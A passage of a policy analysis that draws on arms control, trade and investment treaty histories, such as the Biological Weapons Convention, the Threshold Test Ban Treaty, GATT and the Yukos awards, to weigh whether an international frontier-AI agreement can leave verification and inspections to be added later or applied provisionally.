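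Some treaties seem to have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may gain diplomatic credit for signing and face few consequences for breaking their promises. An AI treaty that required testing could also do harm if a government signed it to deflect criticism and then did less testing. The bare duty would then have a negative value in the break-even formula.

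Studies that measured treaties' effects from the date of signature found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification or entry into force, which favours signing early. Poirier and Hoffman think that negotiating and signing may change governments' behaviour more than the legal steps that follow. If so, a treaty could achieve something before its enforcement rules exist. But governments may also sign when they have already begun to change, in which case signing didn't cause the change.

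Hoffman and colleagues could include only treaties that other researchers had chosen to study, and their 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence. Many treaties may have had effects that nobody has measured well. The case for enforcement is also weaker than the policy advice suggests, since Hoffman and colleagues credit enforcement only with the "potential" to improve treaties.

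### How selection can mislead

Governments don't add enforcement to treaties at random. Mitchell, in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, warns that a fair comparison of treaties has to consider how hard their problems are. Suppose, as an invented example, that treaties on easy problems succeed 80% of the time with or without enforcement, while treaties on hard problems succeed 10% of the time without it and 40% with it. If governments added enforcement only to the treaties on hard problems, treaties with enforcement would succeed half as often as those without it, even though enforcement had raised their success rate from 10% to 40%.

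If governments include enforcement only in treaties where cheating is tempting, all the enforced treaties deal with hard problems and succeed 40% of the time, while the unenforced ones succeed 80% of the time. A researcher who ignored the difficulty of the problems would conclude that enforcement does harm, although it raises the success rate from 10% to 40% where governments use it.

Now suppose that governments accept enforcement only where they already intend to comply. The enforced treaties then deal with easy problems and succeed 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest, so enforcement looks extremely effective even though it caused none of the difference.

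Koremenos's results suggest that the temptation to cheat leads governments to write punishments into treaties. That would make Hoffman and colleagues' estimate of enforcement's effect too low. But her coders judged how tempting cheating was, and a government can be strongly tempted and still have decided to comply. Among treaties on equally hard problems, those with penalties may have had more willing members, which would make the estimate too high. The available figures aren't enough to determine which error is larger.

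Koremenos's sample also contains only agreements that took effect, and Downs's fifty agreements were all in force. Both samples would therefore exclude a draft that collapsed over inspections or a stalled text like the Pandemic Agreement. As a result, they omit some of the worst results both of insisting on a complete text and of leaving part of it for later.

In the treaties these studies cover, governments mostly chose enforcement for themselves. The studies are therefore limited evidence for someone drafting an AI treaty in advance, who wants to know what would happen if governments had to accept enforcement they did not want to reach an agreement.

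### Do soft treaties get stronger?

Downs came closest to testing this. From the same fifty agreements, his team picked fourteen that began in the soft, inclusive way transformationalists recommend and compared them with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later. The typical strict agreement was 53% deeper than the typical soft one. Nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing.

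The strict agreements remained deeper after the researchers allowed for the number of members. They also grew by an average of 308%, which would take a group of five to about twenty, so strong enforcement had not kept later members away. But the average covers only seven agreements, so one or two that grew quickly could account for much of it. The founders of a strict agreement are also likely to be the states that most want it to work.

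A framework convention depends on its members later accepting its protocols. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* tested statistically whether ratifying one treaty makes a state more likely to ratify another, and found that few treaties had this effect. This is only weak evidence against frameworks, because most pairs of environmental treaties have little to do with each other.

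None of these comparisons distinguishes a treaty that will never have enforcement from one whose members have promised to add it. Bernauer and colleagues read each treaty's text and gave it one fixed set of scores. They count both the Montreal and Kyoto protocols as having enforcement, although both left their compliance procedures to a later meeting. A treaty that gets its procedure after three years could therefore receive the same score as one that gets it after twenty. To measure how long such gaps last, researchers would need to record when each missing part was due, who could block it and when it began to work.

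In Downs's examples of successful deepening, stronger enforcement came at the same time as deeper commitments. Early agreements in the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN often did little more than state principles or set up talks, so members had little reason to break them. When European governments deepened their cooperation in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they also strengthened their court's power to punish breaches. Trade negotiators did the same in the Uruguay Round.

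In the European and trade cases, governments strengthened duties and enforcement together. These cases are a precedent for an AI treaty that starts with light duties, such as sharing test methods, and adds inspections when it adds a limit on training. They give much less support to signing a strict training limit now and negotiating inspections later.

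## What happened when arms control treaties left verification for later?

A few arms control treaties set strict limits but added inspections later or not at all, because Cold War governments accepted limits on weapons long before they would accept foreign inspectors. The table compares three such treaties with two from the 1990s whose negotiators wrote the inspection rules first.

| Treaty | Settled at signature | Left for later | How long it took | What closed the gap or kept it open |
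|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Duty to accept inspections, the agency, a timetable | The inspection rules | 3 years 7 months to the first agreement | An existing agency, a deadline, mostly willing states |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A total ban, complaints to the UN Security Council | All inspections, with no promise to add them | Still open after 54 years | No agreed method, decisions by consensus |
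| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | A 150-kiloton limit, monitoring from abroad | Measurement at the test site | 16 years 5 months | A new Soviet policy and joint experiments |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Detailed inspections and an agency | Some technical procedures | 4 years 3 months to entry into force | Not applicable |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | A monitoring network, inspections and an agency | Some technical procedures | Not in force after 30 years | Nine required ratifications are missing |

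### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final wording and removed the on-site verification in the British draft, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It has no clause authorizing verification. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

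The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while preparing to break it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a very large new weapons programme to between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that genetic engineering would produce better weapons. Several of the programme's scientists later said that he cared little about weapons and mainly wanted money and influence. The programme became by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world and ran for more than twenty years, partly hidden inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

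Without verification, it was also hard for the United States to prove that it had stopped developing biological weapons. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing them, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false, but that the information may not have reached the people planning the Soviet programme. In 1972 Soviet officials visited former American weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Proper inspections might have resolved such doubts, although officials who wanted the Soviet programme had little reason to investigate.

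In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only thirteen years later. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. *Nuclear blindness* reports that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993, and that Western experts had been unable to visit the defence ministry's sites.

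Suppose that holding out for inspections in 1972 would have delayed the Biological Weapons Convention until January 1993, when the chemical weapons treaty opened for signature. By the break-even condition, signing without inspections was then the right choice only if the unverified ban has been worth at least 62% as much as a verified one. That figure seems too high for the first two decades, when the Soviet Union was violating the ban on a huge scale.

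But insisting on inspections might have delayed the convention much longer, perhaps indefinitely. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused them in 1972, and it had already decided to build the weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. Nobody can measure that effect, but if it is real, the ban had some value without inspections, even while the Soviet Union, one of its main drafters, was breaking it.

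### Why the protocol talks failed

In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By then Yeltsin had admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme and inspectors had uncovered another in Iraq. Decisions needed consensus, so governments suspected of breaking the convention could block the rules for investigating them.

Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the mandate doomed the talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention by giving every bloc something to hold out for. Russia wanted to define more than a dozen terms and to set the amounts of pathogens a state could hold without suspicion. Ward believes Russia was trying to protect illegal work. A Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to exclude evidence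 from defectors, who had supplied much of what was known about the Soviet programme.

Other governments wanted trade and aid. Iran, India, Pakistan and China proposed a panel that could overrule a country's refusal to export biological equipment. To defend a refusal, the exporting country might have had to reveal its intelligence sources. Developing countries also wanted technical help visits to take priority over random visits to check facilities. If enough laboratories had asked for help, no random visits would have taken place that year.

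In 2001 Tibor Tóth, who chaired the talks on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed wording to a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported using the compromise as the basis for a decision. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and the talks collapsed.

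Mahley, the chief American delegate, explained his country's objections to the biological weapons protocol in a speech to the negotiators (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Chemical weapons inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of recognisable plants, he said, but the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of facilities that could be relevant to biological weapons, and these changed often. He argued that under the protocol, states would declare only some facilities and inspectors would visit only some of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He concluded that no changes to the text could solve this, and that visits would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

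Supporters wanted routine visits to make a government that was considering cheating less sure that it could hide, though they did not expect the visits to uncover a secret weapon. Random tax audits work in roughly this way, deterring some people without having to catch most cheats. Two weeks before the speech, James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told Congress that the protocol was imperfect but would still make the country safer.

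Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because the countries demanding weaker export controls would never have conceded. Support for Tóth's text casts some doubt on that, although agreeing to work from a text is easier than agreeing to be inspected under it. Either way, the convention had been in force for twenty years before anyone negotiated inspections, and by then some parties had much to hide.

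### Another committee in 2027?

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), they all agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a new group on compliance and verification. If it does, the parties will have a group to discuss verification 55 years after the convention opened for signature.

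Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent much of this year arguing about what a committee may discuss. The United States wanted it to focus on the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Others wanted it to consider the whole convention, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. In August the Dutch facilitator won agreement on wording that follows the first article and covers banned activities, germs and toxins, and equipment.

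Governments still disagreed in August about whether to mention legally binding measures, and the United States was among those raising questions. China had called in November 2025 for a binding protocol with effective verification. The secretariat calculated that negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, some of it only informally. That figure could overstate progress, because none of the text takes effect unless negotiators accept all of it, and they have left several of the hardest disputes until last.

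The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions, and either country could block agreement. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that failure could undo years of work. The chairman worries that anything the 2027 conference leaves for further study may have to wait until the next one, in 2032.

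### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a better outcome. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974 and agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country planned to monitor the other mainly with seismographs outside the other's territory.

A seismograph measures how much the ground shakes, and scientists have to work out the yield from that. The relationship depends on the rock. Nevada, where the Americans tested, sits above hot rock that absorbs much of the shaking, while the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits above colder rock that absorbs less. Seismologists eventually settled on roughly these formulas for magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons:

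Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Because of differences in geology, a 150-kiloton explosion registers a seismic magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would give an estimate of about 470 kilotons and make it look as if the Soviet Union was cheating. American officials corrected for the geology, but they argued for years about how large the correction should be.

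Even with the right formula, estimates made from abroad in the 1980s were typically uncertain by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. A country that tested just below the treaty's limit would appear to exceed it nearly half the time.

The two governments had agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have reduced the uncertainty. But the exchange would happen only when they ratified the treaty, so the United States could not get some of the measurements it insisted on having before it would ratify.

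In 1976 the US and Soviet governments each said they would observe the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests even though it was unratified. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence in 1988 and found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with the limit. The limit seems to have held for more than a decade, although each side could check the other's compliance only roughly.

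This was partly because the limit required little of either country. It did restrict them, since both had tested larger weapons in the 1960s, but they could still develop new warheads and test them as often as they liked. The treaty was shallow in Downs's sense, so its success is weak evidence about stricter limits.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site. In the method it proposed, technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The method requires foreigners to work at a nuclear test site. The Soviet Union had long refused this, but Mikhail Gorbachev eventually allowed it. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with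 making ratification possible.

In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new verification protocol, which allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier. After waiting sixteen years for these rules, American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under them.

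Signing early was still probably the right choice. If the United States had insisted on inspectors in 1974, it would have had to wait for Gorbachev anyway. Holding out would have delayed the treaty for about as long as the signed treaty went without inspections, so signing first was better as long as the limit had any value without them. The same reasoning would favour signing an AI treaty early if the obstacle to inspections were a government's general secrecy and the treaty did nothing to prolong that secrecy.

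### A timetable for inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The treaty named the activities to be inspected and left the detailed rules to later agreements between each state and the agency.

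Article III required talks to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force in March 1970, and each agreement to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. States that joined later had to start negotiating by the day they joined. The treaty also forbids its parties to supply states without nuclear weapons with nuclear fuel, or the equipment to make it, unless the fuel is under safeguards. A country that wanted a nuclear power industry therefore had a commercial reason to accept inspectors.

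In 1970 the IAEA opened a committee to its members to draft a model agreement, so that each agreement would not have to be written from scratch. The committee had produced the model by the following spring. Under it, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and inspectors check them. Finland's agreement, the first, took effect in February 1972, just within the deadline.

Some governments used the delay to weaken the inspections. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and worried that inspectors would expose commercial secrets. They had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not ratified it, so they could still stay out if they disliked the rules. The model inspection agreement limited routine inspections to agreed points where nuclear material was used or stored. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, once they knew roughly what inspectors would be allowed to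 see.

Reluctant states could also ignore the timetable, since missing it carried no automatic penalty. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement, due within 18 months, did not take effect until April 1992. Within months, inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

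A larger weakness of the model agreement was that inspectors checked only the material a country declared, so they would not find anything it hid. They had checked Iraq's declared material for years, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme, parts of it at a site they had regularly visited.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that may reveal undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require it, and Brazil and Egypt were among the states that long refused to sign one. Basic inspections had begun in less than four years, but the parties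 took nearly 29 years, and needed a scandal, to agree on a model for finding secret sites.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that governments tolerated an unprecedented degree of outside control, including inspections, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. If so, copying the arms control timetable into an AI treaty would achieve less among governments that were not as worried about AI.

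### Two treaties that started with verification

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention worked out how to verify compliance before the treaty was signed. They spent more than a decade on this in Geneva, and several governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants to find out what would work. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections of suspected sites with no right of refusal. The finished treaty includes a long annex on verification and creates an inspection agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

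States began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The negotiators had allowed at least two years before it took effect, during which a preparatory commission could hire inspectors and write the remaining procedures. The convention took effect in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification, and no particular country had to be among the 65. The US Senate approved it five days before that date, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose its say in setting up the inspection agency.

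The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect even though it required detailed inspections, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They have been less able to deal with undeclared weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the US State Department accused Russia of keeping a secret programme and using chemical weapons in two assassination attempts. Any party can request a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

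Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also completed its verification rules, and they worked to a deadline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was due to expire after 25 years unless its parties extended it. In 1995 they made it permanent and agreed that talks on a test ban should finish by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. States that wanted the test ban could press for a deadline because the nuclear powers wanted the extension.

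Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time. It bans all nuclear explosions, and its protocol provides for a worldwide monitoring system and on-site inspections, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states that had nuclear reactors at the time ratify it. India objected to this rule and refused to sign. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests and that old warheads would stay reliable without testing. In 2026 the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

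The monitoring system already works even though the treaty is not in force, so unfinished verification explains little of the delay. A looser rule for entry into force would have brought the ban into effect for states willing to join, but it would not have bound the holdouts, whose tests matter most.

### Why some gaps closed

Measuring technology explains much of what happened. Seismologists could estimate an explosion's yield and nuclear inspectors could account for uranium by weight, but biologists can grow dangerous germs in an ordinary laboratory. The chemical treaty also bans many chemicals with legitimate uses, but its inspectors have fewer plants to visit, and those plants are easier to recognise. Frontier AI may fall in between, since large data centres are easy to spot but a trained model can be copied onto a few drives.

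Technology was not enough without political change. Scientists knew how to measure explosions with cables years before the Soviet Union let the Americans do it. Gorbachev's new policy on inspections made possible both the 1990 protocol and much of the chemical treaty. Russia's admission in 1992 that the Soviet Union had made biological weapons was also a major political change, but it did not lead to inspections of biological facilities. Negotiators had no method that most of them trusted, and Russia soon became less open.

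Naming the IAEA probably helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty move quickly, because the agency already had inspectors and experience. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent staff of their own until 2006, when they created a three-person support unit. Still, an agency cannot inspect a country that refuses to let it in, as North Korea did for six years.

Deadlines had the least consistent effect. They worked for Finland and the test ban negotiators, but not for North Korea or the US Senate. A deadline can hurry governments that already want an agreement, and it makes delay by others easier to see.

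Five treaties are too few to separate these causes cleanly. The joint experiments of 1988 may be the most useful precedent for AI, because the two governments carried them out before the treaty was ratified. Each let the other measure one explosion, and they compared the results. They did not have to agree on permanent inspections first.

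## Can provisional application bring the missing parts into effect sooner?

American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 without waiting for a ratified treaty. Governments can go further by agreeing to apply a treaty's terms before it enters into force.

A treaty among many states usually takes years to enter into force. Negotiators first adopt a text, and governments sign it. Each government then obtains any approval its own law requires and ratifies the treaty, which is its formal consent. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, such as a minimum number of ratifications. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which is separate from the Vienna ozone convention, sets out the general rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

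A country that has signed a treaty but not yet joined it doesn't have to carry it out. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it won't join. A country that had signed a limit on AI training could probably continue its ordinary training runs until the limit took effect, but rushing to finish models the limit would forbid might violate Article 18.

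Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they arrange otherwise, a state can stop doing so by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

According to the International Law Commission's non-binding *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021), states can agree to provisional application in a separate treaty, through a conference decision, or by accepting another state's declaration. The terms then bind them, and a state that breaks one is responsible under international law. It cannot use its domestic law as an excuse unless the states agreed to limits based on domestic law when they accepted provisional application. Leaving does not cancel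 rights and duties that have already arisen. But the Commission, a UN body of legal experts, declined to set a general notice period, so a state may be able to leave immediately.

### Early application cannot supply missing text

Provisional application can bring a treaty's terms into effect sooner, but it cannot add missing inspections or clarify vague wording. It helps most when negotiators have written the inspection rules in full and only formal consent is missing.

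Provisional application can also help with an enabling clause, though less directly. Governments can't apply rules that nobody has written, but they can apply the articles that create a conference and a secretariat, so that drafting starts sooner. The Commission mentions that monitoring bodies may begin work during provisional application.

Provisional application can therefore shorten the wait for an agreement to enter into force, but not the time governments take to agree on the missing parts. Kyoto's negotiators had a compliance procedure ready four years before the parties could meet to adopt it. Provisional application might have saved much of that time by allowing an earlier first meeting. It would have saved no time for the Biological Weapons Convention, because governments have never agreed on inspection rules to apply.

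### Forty-seven years of temporary trade rules

In 1947 the negotiators of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) wanted their tariff cuts to start quickly, but several governments said that formal entry into force could take a long time. Eight of them, including the United States, Britain and France, signed a short protocol to apply the agreement provisionally from January 1948. Under its terms, reproduced in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, governments would apply the tariff cuts in full but follow the rules on matters such as internal taxes and import quotas only as far as their existing laws allowed. Any government could leave on 60 days' notice.

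Because existing laws were exempt, governments could apply the agreement without first asking their parliaments to change those laws. They expected the charter of a new trade organisation to replace the agreement soon. The US Congress never approved that charter, and the temporary arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the mid-1990s.

The exemptions also lasted. In 1949 a working party let Brazil keep a tax that discriminated against imports, because only the Brazilian Congress could change it. The United States kept a copyright rule from 1891 that favoured American printers. In 1976 Congress set this rule to expire in July 1982, but later postponed the expiry. A GATT panel ruled in 1984 that the exemption was a "one-way street", meaning that a government that had moved towards the common rules could not move back, even to where it had started. The ruling limited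 the exemption, but it took a dispute to establish a principle that the drafters could have written into the protocol in one sentence.

GATT members discussed replacing provisional application with full application several times between 1955 and 1990. In 1955 they agreed that governments could accept the agreement fully and keep their exemptions, but GATT still never formally entered into force. Members already had the tariff cuts, so ratifying would have gained them very little.

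GATT grew stronger despite its provisional start. Bodansky and Diringer point out that it began with no formal organisation and no way of settling disputes, and developed both over time. Only four governments ever withdrew. An AI agreement could grow in the same way if its members gained from it as steadily as traders did from lower tariffs, but that condition is hard to meet when a treaty mainly requires restraint.

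### Russia and the Yukos awards

The Energy Charter Treaty protects foreign investors in the energy industry and lets them take a government to arbitration. Russia signed it in December 1994. Its government sent the treaty to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 1996, but the Duma never approved it, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revival of the Yukos Awards Against Russia* (2020). Article 45 nevertheless required each signatory to apply the treaty provisionally, to the extent that this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations".

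Between 2003 and 2006 Russia imposed enormous tax demands on the oil company Yukos and auctioned off one of its main production businesses. Yukos went bankrupt, and three former shareholders took Russia to arbitration under the treaty. In July 2014 the tribunal awarded them about $50 billion.

Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, arguing in part that Article 45 did not bind it to accept arbitration. The district court in The Hague agreed in 2016 (Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Setting the Stage for the Final Yukos Setting Aside Verdict* (2021)), but the appeal court reversed the decision in 2020. In November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court finally rejected Russia's arguments about the treaty and sent only an allegation of fraud back for a new hearing (Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal’s Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021)). It dismissed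 Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025). The shareholders were still trying to collect in March 2026 (High Court's *Hulley v Russia* (2026)).

Russia had stopped applying the treaty in October 2009, but this did not help it because the treaty protects investments made during provisional application for another twenty years. Canada, by contrast, avoided any penalty under the Kyoto Protocol by withdrawing before the commitment period ended.

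Provisional application can make enforcement binding on a state that never ratifies, but only if the negotiators have written it into the text, as they did with the Energy Charter Treaty's complete arbitration clause. Investors who won under that treaty could also look for Russian property in other countries, whereas a government that won a ruling over a secret training run would have no comparable way to undo the damage.

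The courts spent years deciding what the wording on national law meant. An AI treaty could require each government to list, when it signs, any law that prevents it from applying a particular term. GATT members asked one another for such lists in 1955, but nobody had to supply one.

### Syria's month under the chemical weapons treaty

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 12 September Syria told the UN that it intended to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and formally joined two days later, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2013). The convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October.

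The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on provisional application, and the International Law Commission notes that the negotiators never discussed the possibility. When Syria asked to apply the treaty provisionally, the inspection agency passed the request to the members, and none objected. The Commission's view is that other states must expressly accept a state's declaration that it will apply a treaty provisionally, so drafters should not rely on silence being treated as acceptance again.

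Legally, Syria's offer brought its duties forward by about a month. The agency and the Security Council set out a plan for destroying the weapons on 27 September, and inspectors arrived on 1 October, before the convention was formally in force for Syria. They could move quickly because the agency had existed since 1997 and already had staff, equipment and rules. The threat of air strikes probably mattered more than the legal form. The offer also did not ensure that Syria would comply, as the agency's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

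### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The nuclear test ban treaty has no provisional application clause, but it requires the monitoring system to be ready when the treaty enters into force. So in November 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission to build the system. Most of the 337 planned stations and laboratories now work, and the network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

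The test ban treaty's signatories thus have much of the verification without a ban in force. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty do the reverse. A state can apply the first treaty's ban or the second's export rules early, but the reporting duties start only when the treaty enters into force for that state. Starting verification early, as the test ban treaty does, is more useful for frontier AI, because the hard part is finding out what others are doing.

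Building the network did not bring the treaty into force. It weakened the objection that monitors would miss small tests, but signatories receive the data whether or not they ratify. States that want to keep the option of testing have little reason to give it up just because the monitors work.

### Does an early start reduce the pressure to finish?

Three more agreements help answer this question. In 1994 the United States began to take part provisionally in the UN authority for deep-sea mining, which it could do until November 1998 at the latest. In 2009, when Russia alone was holding up Protocol 14, a set of reforms to the European Court of Human Rights, other members agreed to apply parts of it among themselves. The European Union and Britain applied their post-Brexit trade agreement provisionally from January 2021, with an expiry date for the provisional period that they extended once.

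| Agreement | Period of early application | Final date set in advance? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 1948 to 1995 | No | The WTO replaced it |
| Energy Charter Treaty (Russia) | 1994 to 2009 | No | Russia left without ratifying |
| Deep-sea mining (United States) | 1994 to 1998 | Yes | Participation lapsed without ratification |
| Protocol 14 | 2009 to 2010 | No | Russia ratified and it entered into force |
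| EU–UK trade agreement | January to April 2021 | Yes | It entered into force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (Syria) | September to October 2013 | Yes, 30 days after joining | It entered into force for Syria |

GATT members and Russia faced no final date and put off ratification for as long as it suited them. A final date forced a decision, but not always the one its supporters wanted. The US Senate, for example, let participation in the seabed authority lapse. Six cases are too few to show how often a deadline works.

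Protocol 14 is the most encouraging precedent for getting past a holdout. Russia ratified nine months after the other countries agreed to go ahead without it, although it had also received assurances about how the court would handle Russian cases. Their decision left Russia with less to gain by refusing. The tactic would be weaker against the United States or China, as would other threats to go ahead without a holdout.

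Whether a government ratifies after provisional application may depend mainly on what it still stands to gain. GATT gave its members nearly all its benefits at once, which left them little reason to ratify. An AI treaty could apply its duties early but reserve votes on the governing council, or guaranteed access to shared research, for states that ratify.

### What domestic law allows

An American president needs two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but can make some international agreements under existing laws or the president's constitutional powers. The United States accepted GATT this way. A president probably could not use provisional application to impose wholly new duties on AI companies without Congress. Even after the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress had to pass a law in 1998 setting the terms on which inspectors could enter private plants.

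In the European Union, the Council, which represents the national governments, can authorise provisional application. For important agreements, it usually waits for the European Parliament's consent. When an agreement also covers national powers, the EU commonly applies only the parts within EU powers. National security is the member states' responsibility, so the EU might provisionally apply rules on company testing but not rules on military AI. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since September 2017, and some member states had not ratified it eight years later.

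China's 1990 treaty law requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify political treaties and treaties that conflict with Chinese law. The government can approve many lesser agreements itself. The committee is unlikely to reject a treaty that the Communist Party's leaders want, so provisional application would save less time in China than in the United States. Provisional application also wouldn't persuade leaders who didn't want inspectors.

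### What an AI agreement could start early

The parts best suited to provisional application are those that governments can carry out with their own staff and existing powers. They could open a secretariat, name emergency contacts, agree on a format for test records and let their AI safety institutes test models together. Governments could also start reporting incidents to each other, since the 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents set a precedent with a clause allowing early application. A technical body could begin tracking chip production from data governments already collect, and write the missing annexes during ratification.

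A ban on large training runs is a poor candidate for provisional application. It would probably need new national laws, and a country that stopped its runs could lose ground if a rival applied the ban for a few months and then left, which the default rule would allow. If governments apply such a limit early, the notice period for leaving should be at least as long as the other countries would need to restart their own work.

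Article 25 also lets governments provisionally apply only parts of a treaty, and they may well apply the training limit without the inspections. Drafters can prevent this by letting a state apply the limit provisionally only if it also applies the inspection annex. That requires a finished annex, which an institute can write before any government asks for it.

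## Can an AI agreement fix capability thresholds now and the checking later?

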